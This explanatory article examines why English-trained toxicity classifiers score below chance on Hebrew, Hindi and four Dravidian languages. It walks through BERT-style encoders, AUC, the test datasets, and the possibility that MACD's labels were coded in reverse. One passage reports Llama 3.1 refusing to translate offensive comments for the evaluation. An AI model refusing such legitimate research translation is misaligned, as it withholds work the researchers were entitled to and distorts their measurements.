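# Why toxicity classifiers trained on English data perform near chance on several non-Latin-script languages

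## How does a toxicity classifier work, and what does chance performance mean?

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic. Websites use these scores to hide comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first, and developers of language models use them to filter training text. Definitions of "toxic" vary. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines it as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation, while other researchers ask their annotators about abusive, offensive or hateful text. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as one task because most test datasets use the terms almost interchangeably.

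Bell and colleagues, mostly at Meta's research lab FAIR, ran eight openly available classifiers on comments in 17 languages. In Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, the best of them scored between 0.38 and 0.46 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. Scores in all six languages were still below 0.5 when the comments were first translated into English.

### From text to score

All eight classifiers share one design. A tokeniser, a fixed procedure with a fixed vocabulary, first cuts the text into pieces. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so *unfriendliness* might become *un*, *friend*, *li* and *ness*. Each piece has its own row in a table of vectors (lists of numbers), and these vectors go into the encoder.

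The encoder is a large pretrained network. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google with a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable weights. In every layer, the vector of each piece takes in information from the pieces to its left and right, so the vector for *trash* in "take out the trash" differs from the one in "you are trash". The network learns to do this during pretraining. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of English Wikipedia and books, selected 15% of the pieces, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. This training needs no human labels and isn't specifically about toxicity.

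Fine-tuning turns the encoder into a classifier. The tokeniser puts a special classification marker in front of every text, and the marker's vector after the last layer, $C$, stands for the text as a whole. One new output layer with weights $W$ converts it into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

The softmax function scales the outputs so that they add up to 1, and the probability of the label "toxic" is the score. For two labels, the new layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Training on labelled comments then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct label. This took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any of their tasks. Reducing a text to one vector can lose information, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues in which the other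 pieces' vectors held useful information that the marker's vector lacked.

The classifier learns general language patterns from the pretraining text and nearly everything specific to toxicity from the labelled comments. Shortcomings in either source can make it perform poorly in a new language.

### The Jigsaw data

Three of the eight classifiers use labelled comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The collection method comes from *Ex Machina*, in which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) drew on 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. Only about 1% of a random sample were personal attacks, too few to train on, so they added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked those users for personal attacks. About 17% of the added comments were attacks. At least ten paid annotators judged each of the 115,737 comments. Their agreement was 0.45 on a measure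 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the labels are noisy even for English readers judging English text.

Jigsaw then ran three public competitions. Hanu and Thewlis describe them in *Detoxify*, along with the classifiers they trained for them. The first, in 2018, used Wikipedia comments with labels such as "toxic", "threat" and "insult". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that the English training set had about 160,000 comments. The second added comments from the Civil Comments platform, where Borkan and colleagues count nearly two million labelled examples. The third, in 2020, asked entrants to learn from English labels and tested them in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish, but not in Hebrew or the five Indian languages.

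Hanu and Thewlis warn that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably score high whatever its tone. Borkan and colleagues note more generally that such systems tend to learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. A classifier could probably do well on this data with little more than a good list of English insults, which would be of limited use in Tamil.

### Multilingual encoders and zero-shot transfer

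BERT was pretrained on English text, so a classifier built on it, such as Hanu and Thewlis's toxic-bert, needs text in other languages to be translated first. Multilingual encoders are meant to remove that limit. Google's mBERT has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with one vocabulary for all of them.

DistilBERT-multilingual is a smaller copy of mBERT and underlies the classifier with the best direct score in each of the six languages. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes the technique, called distillation. The small network keeps every second layer of the large one and is trained to reproduce the large one's full set of probabilities for each hidden piece, including the small probabilities it gives to wrong answers. The English DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance on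 a standard set of language tasks. The multilingual version shrinks less, from 177 to 134 million weights according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for DistilBERT base multilingual (cased)*, because halving the layers doesn't reduce the large vocabulary table. Its list of languages includes all six.

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced the third encoder, XLM-R, in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained it on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages instead of Wikipedia, and used a vocabulary of 250,000 pieces.

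All three are attractive for zero-shot transfer, which means using a classifier in a language for which it had no labelled examples. If the encoder gives an English insult and its Hindi equivalent similar vectors, an output layer trained on the English one should also work on the Hindi one. mBERT was not explicitly trained to produce similar vectors across languages, and its training data had no translations or language labels. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suspect that pieces of text common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, cause the model to map the words around them into a shared space.

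Their experiments give reason to expect transfer even between scripts. They fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and it then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although the fine-tuning data contained no labelled words in Devanagari. When they trained English-only BERT to find names and tested it on a language in another script, it scored near zero. Wu and Dredze (2019) tested mBERT on five tasks across 39 languages in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* and found it competitive with the best published zero-shot methods on each task.

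Models lose some accuracy when they transfer from English to other languages. The table shows accuracy on XNLI after fine-tuning on English only. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing would get about 33%.

| Encoder | Layers | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-multilingual | 6 | 78.2% | 54.7% |
| mBERT | 12 | 82.1% | 58.5% |
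| XLM-R (large) | 24 | 89.1% | 73.8% |

Conneau and colleagues report 60.0% for mBERT and 76.9% for XLM-R in Hindi. Both scores are considerably lower than in English but still far above chance. However, none of these tasks is toxicity detection. The developer of *toxic comment classifier*, another DistilBERT-multilingual model fine-tuned on Jigsaw comments, warns users that a multilingual base does not make the fine-tuned model multilingual.

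### The scripts

The six languages use six different scripts, and none shares letters with English. Hebrew writers mostly leave out vowels, so ספר can be read as *sefer* ("book") or *sapar* ("barber"), depending on context. Hindi uses Devanagari, and Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam each have their own script. In all five scripts, a consonant letter includes a vowel by default, and a sign attached to the letter replaces that vowel. In Devanagari, for example, क is *ka*, कि is *ki* and कु is *ku*. Computers store the letter and the vowel sign as separate characters, which gives a tokeniser more places to split a word.

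An encoder's knowledge of a language can depend on the script the language is written in. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on Hindi and English and tested it on text that mixed the two. The model labelled 86.6% of words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari and 50.4% when the same Hindi was in Latin letters, as people often type it online.

### AUC as a ranking probability

The scale in Bell and colleagues' comparison is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches against the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score moves from high to low. The area under it equals a probability that is easier to think about. Pick one toxic and one harmless text at random, with scores $s_T$ and $s_H$. Then

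$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_T > s_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_T = s_H)$$

In words, it is the chance that the toxic text gets the higher score, with ties counting half.

Three toxic and three harmless comments make nine such pairs. Suppose three classifiers score them as follows:

| Classifier | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
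| B | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 4.5 of 9 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |

Classifier A makes one mistake, scoring a harmless comment at 0.5 and a toxic one at 0.4. B's highest-scoring toxic comment scores above all three harmless ones, the middle one scores above one and ties with another, and the lowest scores below all three, so B's scores don't help distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. C ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly. With only nine pairs, a single swap changes the AUC by 0.11, so C's 0.44 could easily be due to chance. The same AUC from thousands of comments would be much harder to attribute to chance.

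Swapping the labels, so that toxic comments count as harmless and harmless ones as toxic, makes every correctly ordered pair wrong and every wrongly ordered pair correct, while ties stay ties. An AUC of $A$ therefore becomes $1 - A$. Classifier A falls from 0.89 to 0.11 without any change in its scores, and C rises from 0.44 to 0.56. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on gene-expression tests, points out that reversing the scores instead of the labels has the same effect. The least informative AUC is therefore 0.5, and a classifier at 0.1 ranks texts as well as one at 0.9 once its scores are reversed. Labelled examples in the language concerned are needed to tell whether the scores should be reversed.

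### Why a bad threshold cannot explain a low AUC

To act on a score, a moderator has to choose a threshold and treat everything above it as toxic. Accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, depends on that threshold. So does F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that are flagged). With a threshold of 0.3, classifier A catches all three toxic comments and wrongly flags one harmless one, for an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.86. With a threshold of 0.95, it flags nothing, so accuracy drops to 50% and F1 to zero. The AUC is 0.89 in both cases because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the comments, which the threshold doesn't change.

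A useless model can also have high accuracy. In Wulczyn and colleagues' data, 11.7% of the comments are attacks, so a program that calls every comment harmless is right 88.3% of the time. If it does this by giving every comment the same score, its AUC is 0.5.

A classifier may give all comments lower scores in Telugu than in English. A threshold chosen on English comments would then catch almost nothing in Telugu, but a uniform drop would not change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Bell and colleagues chose AUC to avoid having to set thresholds. An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier ranks toxic comments below non-toxic ones more often than above them, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. In one part of the study, where a large language model gave only yes-or-no labels, they used accuracy instead, and those figures are not comparable with the AUC scores.

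### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

How well a classifier ranks also depends on how much the test resembles its training data. Bell and colleagues call a test in-distribution when the classifier's training data includes the training part of the same dataset, and out-of-distribution otherwise. In their example, a classifier is trained on French social media posts, so other French posts of that kind are in-distribution, but French video comments are out-of-distribution even though the language is the same.

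High in-distribution scores are not hard to get. Wulczyn and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.966 on English Wikipedia comments with a small network that had no pretrained encoder and used only counts of short character sequences. Scores usually fall outside the training distribution. For Russian, the best in-distribution classifier in Bell and colleagues' comparison has an AUC of 0.97 and the best out-of-distribution one has 0.81; for Turkish, the AUCs are 0.94 and 0.75. Both out-of-distribution scores come from the DistilBERT-multilingual classifier trained on Jigsaw data, the same one that stays below 0.5 in the six languages. Russian is also written in a non-Latin script, so a change of script does not always reduce performance to chance.

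Bell and colleagues had no in-distribution classifier for the six languages. The test comments in those languages differ from the Jigsaw data in language, script and source at the same time, so nobody can tell from the AUC alone which of these differences lowered performance.

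## What was measured in Hebrew, Hindi and the Dravidian languages?

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues compare two ways to moderate comments in a language with no labelled training data. A moderator can run an available classifier on the original text (direct classification), or translate the text into English and classify the translation (translate-then-classify). They favour translation, which gave the higher AUC in 13 of the 16 languages with an out-of-distribution score. The low scores are a by-product of this comparison, and the exact figures appear only in an appendix.

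The six languages come from three different families. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu are Dravidian languages, spoken mainly in southern India. Hindi is Indo-European and distantly related to English, while Hebrew is a Semitic language like Arabic.

### Languages and test comments

Bell and colleagues looked for test data in earlier papers and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They accepted only texts that people had written and labelled. A dataset also needed a permissive licence, a clear origin and open access online.

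Ten datasets met these conditions. Eight cover one language each: Amharic, Arabic, German, Hebrew, Portuguese, Russian, Thai and Ukrainian. The Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish data come from Jigsaw's 2020 competition. The data for all five Indian languages come from MACD, a collection of comments from the Indian social network ShareChat that Gupta and colleagues published in 2022.

The classifiers ran only on the test portion of each dataset. Each Indian language had between 5,170 and 6,728 comments. Hebrew had 500, the fewest of any language, and Portuguese had the most, with 21,000.

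### Which classifiers ran in which languages

Bell and colleagues searched Hugging Face for "toxic" and "toxicity". They kept the eight classifiers that supported English or at least one of the 17 languages and had a permissive licence, documented training data, and many downloads and likes.

Four of the eight each cover a single language other than English: Spanish, German, Russian or Amharic. A fifth, toxic-bert, covers only English and so scored only translations. The other three cover several languages:

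- CitizenLab's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity* comes from a Belgian company that makes software for public consultations. Its encoder is DistilBERT-multilingual, and Bell and colleagues count it as supporting 102 languages.
- TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages* (2024) comes from the organisers of a research competition on rewriting toxic texts in neutral words. Its encoder is the large version of XLM-R, and its languages include Arabic and Hindi.
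- The multilingual *Detoxify* classifier also uses XLM-R. It covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

Bell and colleagues ran a classifier only on datasets in languages they considered it to support. This left CitizenLab's classifier as the only candidate for Hebrew, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Hindi had two candidates, CitizenLab's and TextDetox's.

They then reported the highest AUC among each language's candidates. This slightly favours languages with more candidates, because the best of three scores on the same test tends to be higher than a single score. Spanish, for instance, had three out-of-distribution candidates.

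### Scores in the original languages

The table shows the best out-of-distribution AUC for direct classification. It leaves out Amharic, whose only direct score (0.88) is in-distribution.

| Language | Script | Test comments | AUC | Encoder of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 5,846 | 0.92 | XLM-R |
| Spanish | Latin | 8,438 | 0.88 | XLM-R |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 14,412 | 0.81 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
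| French | Latin | 10,920 | 0.79 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Italian | Latin | 8,494 | 0.78 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Turkish | Latin | 14,000 | 0.75 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Portuguese | Latin | 21,000 | 0.69 | XLM-R |
| German | Latin | 3,398 | 0.67 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 5,000 | 0.64 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Thai | Thai | 2,794 | 0.57 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
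| Hindi | Devanagari | 6,728 | 0.46 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 500 | 0.44 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Telugu | Telugu | 6,000 | 0.43 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Kannada | Kannada | 6,587 | 0.42 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Tamil | Tamil | 6,000 | 0.42 | DistilBERT-multilingual |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 5,170 | 0.38 | DistilBERT-multilingual |

Four of the ten languages here that use a non-Latin script score above 0.5, so script alone does not separate high scores from low ones. Arabic has the highest score of all, and Russian scores higher than every Latin-script language except Spanish. Ukrainian, at 0.64, is close to German and Portuguese. Thai, which has its own script and normally puts no spaces between words, still scores slightly better than guessing.

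Script could still contribute, since all six scores below 0.5 are for languages written in non-Latin scripts, and no Latin-script language scores below 0.67. But there must be some other difference between, for example, Hindi and Russian, which both use non-Latin scripts.

The Arabic score of 0.92 came from a different classifier, which TextDetox fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled texts in each of nine languages, including Arabic. The score shows that a classifier trained on Arabic can handle Arabic from a new source, but it doesn't show that training on English comments carries over to Arabic.

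Following one classifier across languages gives a fairer comparison. CitizenLab's classifier has the best score in 13 of the 16 languages, ranging from 0.81 in Russian to 0.38 in Malayalam. Its encoder, training comments and fine-tuned weights are the same each time, so the gap must come from the languages or the test comments. Some of its better scores may be partly due to similar training material, since the French, Italian and Turkish test comments come from a Jigsaw competition, as do its English training comments. But the Russian, German, Ukrainian and Thai comments come from other collections, and it still scores between 0.57 and 0.81 on those.

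Translation did not rescue the six languages. Their best translated scores in *Translate, then Detect* lie between 0.44 and 0.49.

### What CitizenLab's classifier was built for

CitizenLab uploaded the model in January 2022 and wrote its description that December. The description lists ten languages, all written in the Latin script: English, Dutch, French, Portuguese, Italian, Spanish, German, Danish, Polish and Afrikaans. It doesn't list any of the six languages, or Russian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Thai.

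The only training data CitizenLab names is the English dataset from Jigsaw's first competition. The description lists nine other languages without explaining why, and mentions no labelled or translated comments in them. The reported accuracy is 94%, which sounds better than it is because most comments in such data are harmless. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments with equal weight, is 0.85. CitizenLab gives no results by language, and both of its worked examples are in English.

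The figure of 102 languages probably comes from the encoder. Hugging Face's list of the 104 languages in DistilBERT-multilingual's pretraining includes 16 of the 17 in the comparison. The exception is Amharic, the only language without an out-of-distribution score. That would make sense if Bell and colleagues assumed the classifier covered every language its encoder was pretrained on. But pretraining on Telugu Wikipedia doesn't train an encoder to recognize which Telugu comments people consider toxic.

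They seem to have applied a stricter standard to the two multilingual XLM-R classifiers, counting only the languages each classifier's developers list. XLM-R's pretraining covers all six languages too. If that coverage were enough, both classifiers would have been candidates in Hebrew and the Dravidian languages. They might well have done better there, since large XLM-R is 19 percentage points more accurate than DistilBERT-multilingual on the Urdu inference test. Applying the stricter standard to every classifier, however, would have left Hebrew and the Dravidian languages with no direct scores.

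Testing a classifier outside its listed languages is still reasonable, because people use multilingual models this way and it sometimes works. CitizenLab's model did better in Russian and Turkish, which are not on its list, than in German, which is. But the result for Hebrew and the Dravidian languages comes from one small classifier from 2022, so it can't show whether other classifiers trained on English comments would also fail there.

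### The Hindi classifier that did no better

Hindi is the only one of the six languages in which any of the eight classifiers had labelled training examples. TextDetox collected 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless Hindi texts from two earlier projects, one on hostile posts and one on hate speech and offensive content. CitizenLab's classifier still has the best Hindi score, 0.46, so TextDetox's cannot have scored higher, even though its training data should have given it a clear advantage over CitizenLab's.

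This is surprising given the classifier's results on its own data. TextDetox set aside a fifth of its texts as a test set, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. It reports an F1 of 0.94 in Hindi, the third highest of its nine languages, and 0.78 in Arabic, among the lowest. Bell and colleagues found the reverse order, with an AUC of 0.92 in Arabic and at most 0.46 in Hindi. F1 and AUC can't be compared directly, but an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test means the classifier labeled nearly all the texts correctly.

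A lack of labelled Hindi therefore can't be the whole explanation for the Hindi result. The classifier may have learned features of its two Hindi sources that don't help on ShareChat comments. Scores tend to drop when the source changes, but a drop from almost always right to no better than guessing would be unusually large, and the same classifier performed well on a new source in Arabic.

Bell and colleagues report only the best score for each language, so readers can't tell how far below 0.46 TextDetox's classifier fell. An AUC of 0.45 would mean that it learned almost nothing useful for these comments, while an AUC of 0.10 would mean that it ranked the comments well but in reverse order, which would point to a problem with how someone coded the labels or read the scores.

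TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025), a newer model that was not part of the comparison, has an F1 of 0.88 in Hebrew and 0.97 in Hindi on TextDetox's own data. Hebrew itself is therefore unlikely to be too difficult for this kind of classifier. The same model reaches only 0.61 on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that people often type in Latin letters. It covers none of the four Dravidian languages.

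### Six languages but only two datasets

The classifiers score below 0.5 on all five languages in MACD and on the Hebrew dataset, and above 0.5 on every language in the other eight datasets. It is therefore as accurate to say that they failed on two datasets as that they failed in six languages.

The five Indian scores all come from MACD, so they are not independent. All five would be lower if ShareChat users write in an unusual way or if MACD's annotators had a different idea of abuse from Jigsaw's. An error in reading MACD's labels could also affect all five. Bell and colleagues tested the Indian languages only on MACD and used it for no other languages, so they can't separate the effect of language from that of the dataset. Tamil or Hindi comments from a second source would have helped.

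Hebrew is the only one of the six languages with a separate source, which makes it a useful check, but its test has only 500 texts. If the share of toxic comments is similar, the random error in an AUC from a test that size is three to four times as large as in one from the MACD tests. The Hebrew score of 0.44 is therefore much less certain than the similar scores in Tamil and Telugu.

Bell and colleagues estimated how much text is available in each language by counting documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages. The six languages also have the fewest documents of the 16 in the table, from 2.3 million in Kannada to 20.6 million in Hindi. Thai comes next with 35.9 million, and also has the next-lowest AUC. The low scores therefore coincide with non-Latin scripts, scarce web text and two particular datasets, and 16 languages are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

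Bell and colleagues warn against reading much into the result for any single language, because their datasets come from different kinds of websites and the annotators followed different instructions, some looking for hate speech and others for toxicity. They ask readers to treat the findings as "indicative of general trends" in how useful translation is, and suggest that labelled data covering many languages at once would solve the problem. Their warning is about translation, but it applies equally to the direct scores. They do not explain why six languages score below 0.5.

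## Are the scores at chance, or is the ranking reversed?

A classifier that cannot process Tamil should get an AUC of about 0.5 on Tamil comments, because its scores would be unrelated to abuse and a toxic comment would outscore a harmless one about half the time. An AUC of 0.42 therefore needs a further explanation, which could be chance variation in the sample, a real tendency to score toxic comments lower, or a mistake in the evaluation.

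### Could the low scores be luck?

The AUC is directly related to an older statistic, the Mann-Whitney U, as *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) notes. U is the number of toxic-harmless pairs that the classifier puts in the right order. With $m$ toxic and $n$ harmless texts there are $mn$ pairs, so the AUC is $U/(mn)$. If the scores are unrelated to toxicity, the AUC varies around 0.5 from sample to sample with a standard error of

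$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

About 95% of such AUCs fall within two standard errors of 0.5.

*HCDIR* (Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,496 abusive and 3,232 harmless comments in MACD's Hindi test set, which gives the AUC a standard error of 0.0070 at chance. The Hindi AUC of 0.46 is 0.04 below 0.5, or 5.7 standard errors. A classifier scoring at chance would show a gap that large in fewer than one in ten million samples.

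| Language | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | Standard error | Direct AUC: standard errors below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | about 240 | about 260 | 0.0259 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 3,496 | 3,232 | 0.0070 | 5.7 |
| Telugu | 3,194 | 2,806 | 0.0075 | 9.4 |
| Tamil | 2,795 | 3,205 | 0.0075 | 10.7 |
| Kannada | about 3,230 | about 3,360 | 0.0071 | 11.2 |
| Malayalam | about 2,330 | about 2,840 | 0.0081 | 14.9 |

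The Kannada and Malayalam counts are estimates that assume the test sets have the same share of abusive comments as the full dataset. *MACD* (Gupta, Roychowdhury et al.) puts that share at 49% for Kannada and 45% for Malayalam. (The paper's text gives 48% for Malayalam, which makes almost no difference here.) The Hebrew estimate comes from *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT* (Hamad, Jarrar et al.), which drew its 500 test tweets from a pool of 1,200 offensive and 1,300 harmless ones.

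These figures somewhat overstate the certainty of the result. The formula assumes that comments are independent, but about 70,000 users wrote MACD's 152,000 comments, and comments by the same person probably resemble each other. The published AUCs are also rounded to two decimals. Even if the true standard errors were twice as large, the Hindi AUC would still be almost three standard errors below 0.5, and the Malayalam AUC more than seven.

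So luck can't account for the five Indian-language scores. They are "near chance" only in the sense that a classifier with an AUC of 0.46 is about as unhelpful to a moderator as guessing. The Hebrew result is less clear. Its score is 2.3 standard errors from chance, a gap that guessing would produce about once in 50 samples, so one such result among 16 languages would not be very surprising.

### The translated scores

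Translating text into English should remove any problem with reading the script. It raised the best AUC in most languages, for example from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.57 to 0.67 in Thai. But in the six languages, *Translate, then Detect* reports scores after translation of 0.44 (Hebrew, Hindi and Tamil), 0.45 (Kannada and Malayalam) and 0.49 (Telugu). Telugu's score is consistent with chance, while those of the other four Indian languages are still six to nine standard errors below 0.5.

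Each of these scores is the best from a large group. Bell and colleagues had five translation systems and four English classifiers, which makes 20 combinations per language. If all 20 were guessing, the best would probably score slightly above 0.5. But every combination they ran on Hindi must have scored 0.44 or less, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model, paired with the English classifier toxic-bert. The same pairing scored 0.88 in French and 0.89 in Arabic.

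The winning combinations of classifier and translation model are also strange. In all six languages, CitizenLab's classifier gets the best score on translated text, which it does in none of the other eleven. The winning translations in the six always come from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In nine of the other eleven, they come from GPT-4o, a much larger model.

Reversed labels would produce this pattern. Suppose three systems have true AUCs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.56. If the evaluation swaps the toxic and harmless labels, their scores become 0.15, 0.30 and 0.44. Better translations and classifiers would get lower scores, so a researcher who reports the highest score would pick 0.44, which belongs to the weakest system.

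The Hindi result for direct classification is also consistent with reversed labels. TextDetox's classifier, which was trained on labelled Hindi examples, had an AUC no higher than CitizenLab's 0.46. If the labels were reversed, its true AUC was at least 0.54 and could have been far higher.

### How the datasets code their labels

Classifiers usually use 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, but Singh and colleagues say MACD's files use 0 for abusive comments and 1 for non-abusive ones. Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues (2024) give the same coding in *Breaking the Silence*. They used the Hindi and Tamil parts of MACD to train a detector of gendered abuse. They also combined MACD with a set of tweets in which 1 means abuse, so anyone repeating that step has to flip one set of labels first.

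The class counts support this reading. Singh and colleagues count 52% of the Hindi comments, 46% of the Tamil and 52% of the Telugu as hateful, which are the same shares that Gupta and colleagues published for abusive comments. If Singh and colleagues had swapped the two codes, their Tamil share would have been 54%.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss because a model trained and tested on MACD learns the coding from the labels, so its accuracy is the same whichever number stands for abuse. The problem only appears when a classifier trained on other data, with 1 for toxic, is scored against MACD's labels. All the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* were tested this way.

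That shows how the error could have happened, but not that it did. Bell and colleagues may well have noticed the coding and converted it, but they do not state which number they treated as toxic. The version they published in November 2025 has the same scores as the September preprint, with no correction.

Less evidence is available for Hebrew. Hamad and colleagues labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, violent, pornographic or not offensive, and merged the first four classes into one for their experiments. Neither their paper nor the dataset's Hugging Face page, SinaLab's *Hebrew Corpus*, gives a numerical code for the labels. Reversed Hebrew labels would also require a separate mistake, since the data come from a different group in a different format.

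### MACD's own translation test

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar experiment three years earlier and got equally odd results. They took MuRIL, an encoder that Google pretrained on English and 16 Indian languages, and fine-tuned it on three English datasets of hateful and offensive text. They then translated MACD's test comments into English with Google Translate and used the model to classify them.

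| Language | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy of calling everything abusive / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 45.3% | 32.6% | 52% / 48% |
| Tamil | 43.7% | 32.2% | 47% / 53% |
| Telugu | 50.9% | 34.9% | 53% / 47% |
| Kannada | 45.1% | 33.0% | 49% / 51% |
| Malayalam | 43.4% | 32.5% | 45% / 55% |

In every language except Telugu, the model did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every comment, whichever answer that is. (For Kannada and Malayalam this again assumes that the test set has the full dataset's class shares.)

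Gupta and colleagues conclude that models trained on English abuse don't transfer well to translated Indian comments. They suggest that culture, politics and religion shape what counts as abuse, so a model trained on other societies' comments misses much of it. For example, a remark questioning why a woman wears a headscarf counts as abusive under their guidelines but may contain no word that an English classifier associates with insults. This could well explain why a model misses abuse, but not why it would do worse than always giving the same answer.

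The two published measures contain more information than they seem to. Let $t_a$ be the number of abusive comments the model classified correctly, $t_h$ the number of harmless ones, and $w$ the total number of errors. With two classes, every error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for the other, so

$$F1_a = \frac{2t_a}{2t_a + w}, \qquad F1_h = \frac{2t_h}{2t_h + w}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. Accuracy gives how many answers are wrong ($w$) and how many are correct ($t_a + t_h$). Macro-F1 then determines how the correct answers are split between the classes, but not which class has more of them.

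In Telugu, the model classified 3,053 of 6,000 comments correctly. For its macro-F1 to be 34.9%, it must have got about 3,012 right in one class and 41 in the other. The 3,012 must be abusive comments, because the test set has only 2,806 harmless ones. If the reported scores are accurate, the model labeled 96% of the comments abusive. It labeled only 223 harmless, and 182 of those were abusive.

With reversed labels, the same numbers describe a much more ordinary classifier. It flagged 223 comments as abusive, was right about 182 of them, and let everything else through. Hindi and Tamil fit the same description:

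| Language | Comments flagged, if the labels were reversed | Share of these that are abusive | Share of all abusive comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 571 | 89% | 15% |
| Tamil | 323 | 77% | 9% |
| Telugu | 223 | 82% | 6% |

The Hindi and Tamil figures could also come from a model that flags few comments, with the labels read correctly. But then only 20% of the comments it flagged in Hindi and 10% in Tamil would be abusive, far below the share of abusive comments in the test set as a whole. The Telugu class counts rule out this explanation for Telugu.

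If the cultural explanation is right, we would expect a classifier to catch the few comments with obvious insults and miss the rest. Gupta and colleagues' practical conclusion would therefore survive a correction, which would raise accuracy in four of the languages and lower it slightly in Telugu, leaving accuracy between 49% and 57%. But the calculation suggests that a coding error is likely in this experiment, which used the same dataset and the same kind of outside classifier as the later comparison.

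However, Gupta and colleagues also tested a MACD-trained model on HASOC, a collection of Hindi posts from Twitter and Facebook, without first training it on HASOC. It classified 76.6% of the posts correctly, so they must have matched the two datasets' codes in that experiment, although they may not have done so every time.

### Could the ranking really be reversed?

The low scores might instead be genuine, and one possible cause is refusal. Language models with safety training sometimes decline to translate offensive text, as Bell and colleagues found with Llama 3.1. If the model responds to an abusive comment with an apology, the classifier gives the apology a low score. The model translates harmless comments normally, and these get higher scores, so refusals alone can push the AUC below 0.5.

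This probably happened to some comments. Annotators who checked suspected refusals in Malayalam confirmed three quarters of them. But refusals can't explain the direct scores, which involve no translation, or why no other translation system did better. Bell and colleagues also tried NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and a version of Llama 3.1 they had fine-tuned for translation. The fine-tuned version translated every comment in the annotators' sample that the original had refused. Llama 3.1 also refused comments in German and Ukrainian, and the best scores on translated comments in those two languages were above 0.8.

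The choice of test comments could also explain the scores. Gupta and colleagues looked for comments that users had reported or that contained common abusive words, so many of the harmless ones contain such words too. A classifier that reacts mostly to insults would separate these poorly from real abuse. If the harmless comments contained more strong language than the abusive ones, it would even rank the harmless ones as more toxic.

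Evidence from MACD makes a reversed ranking unlikely. After training on MACD, a simple model that only weighs the words in a comment classifies 81 to 87% of the test comments correctly. Gupta and colleagues examined the errors of a stronger model and found harmless comments that it had flagged because they contained words more common in abusive ones. One was a famous film line telling a woman not to dance in front of "these dogs". Such comments lower a classifier's score, but they are exceptions, since the words more common in abusive comments usually do indicate abuse.

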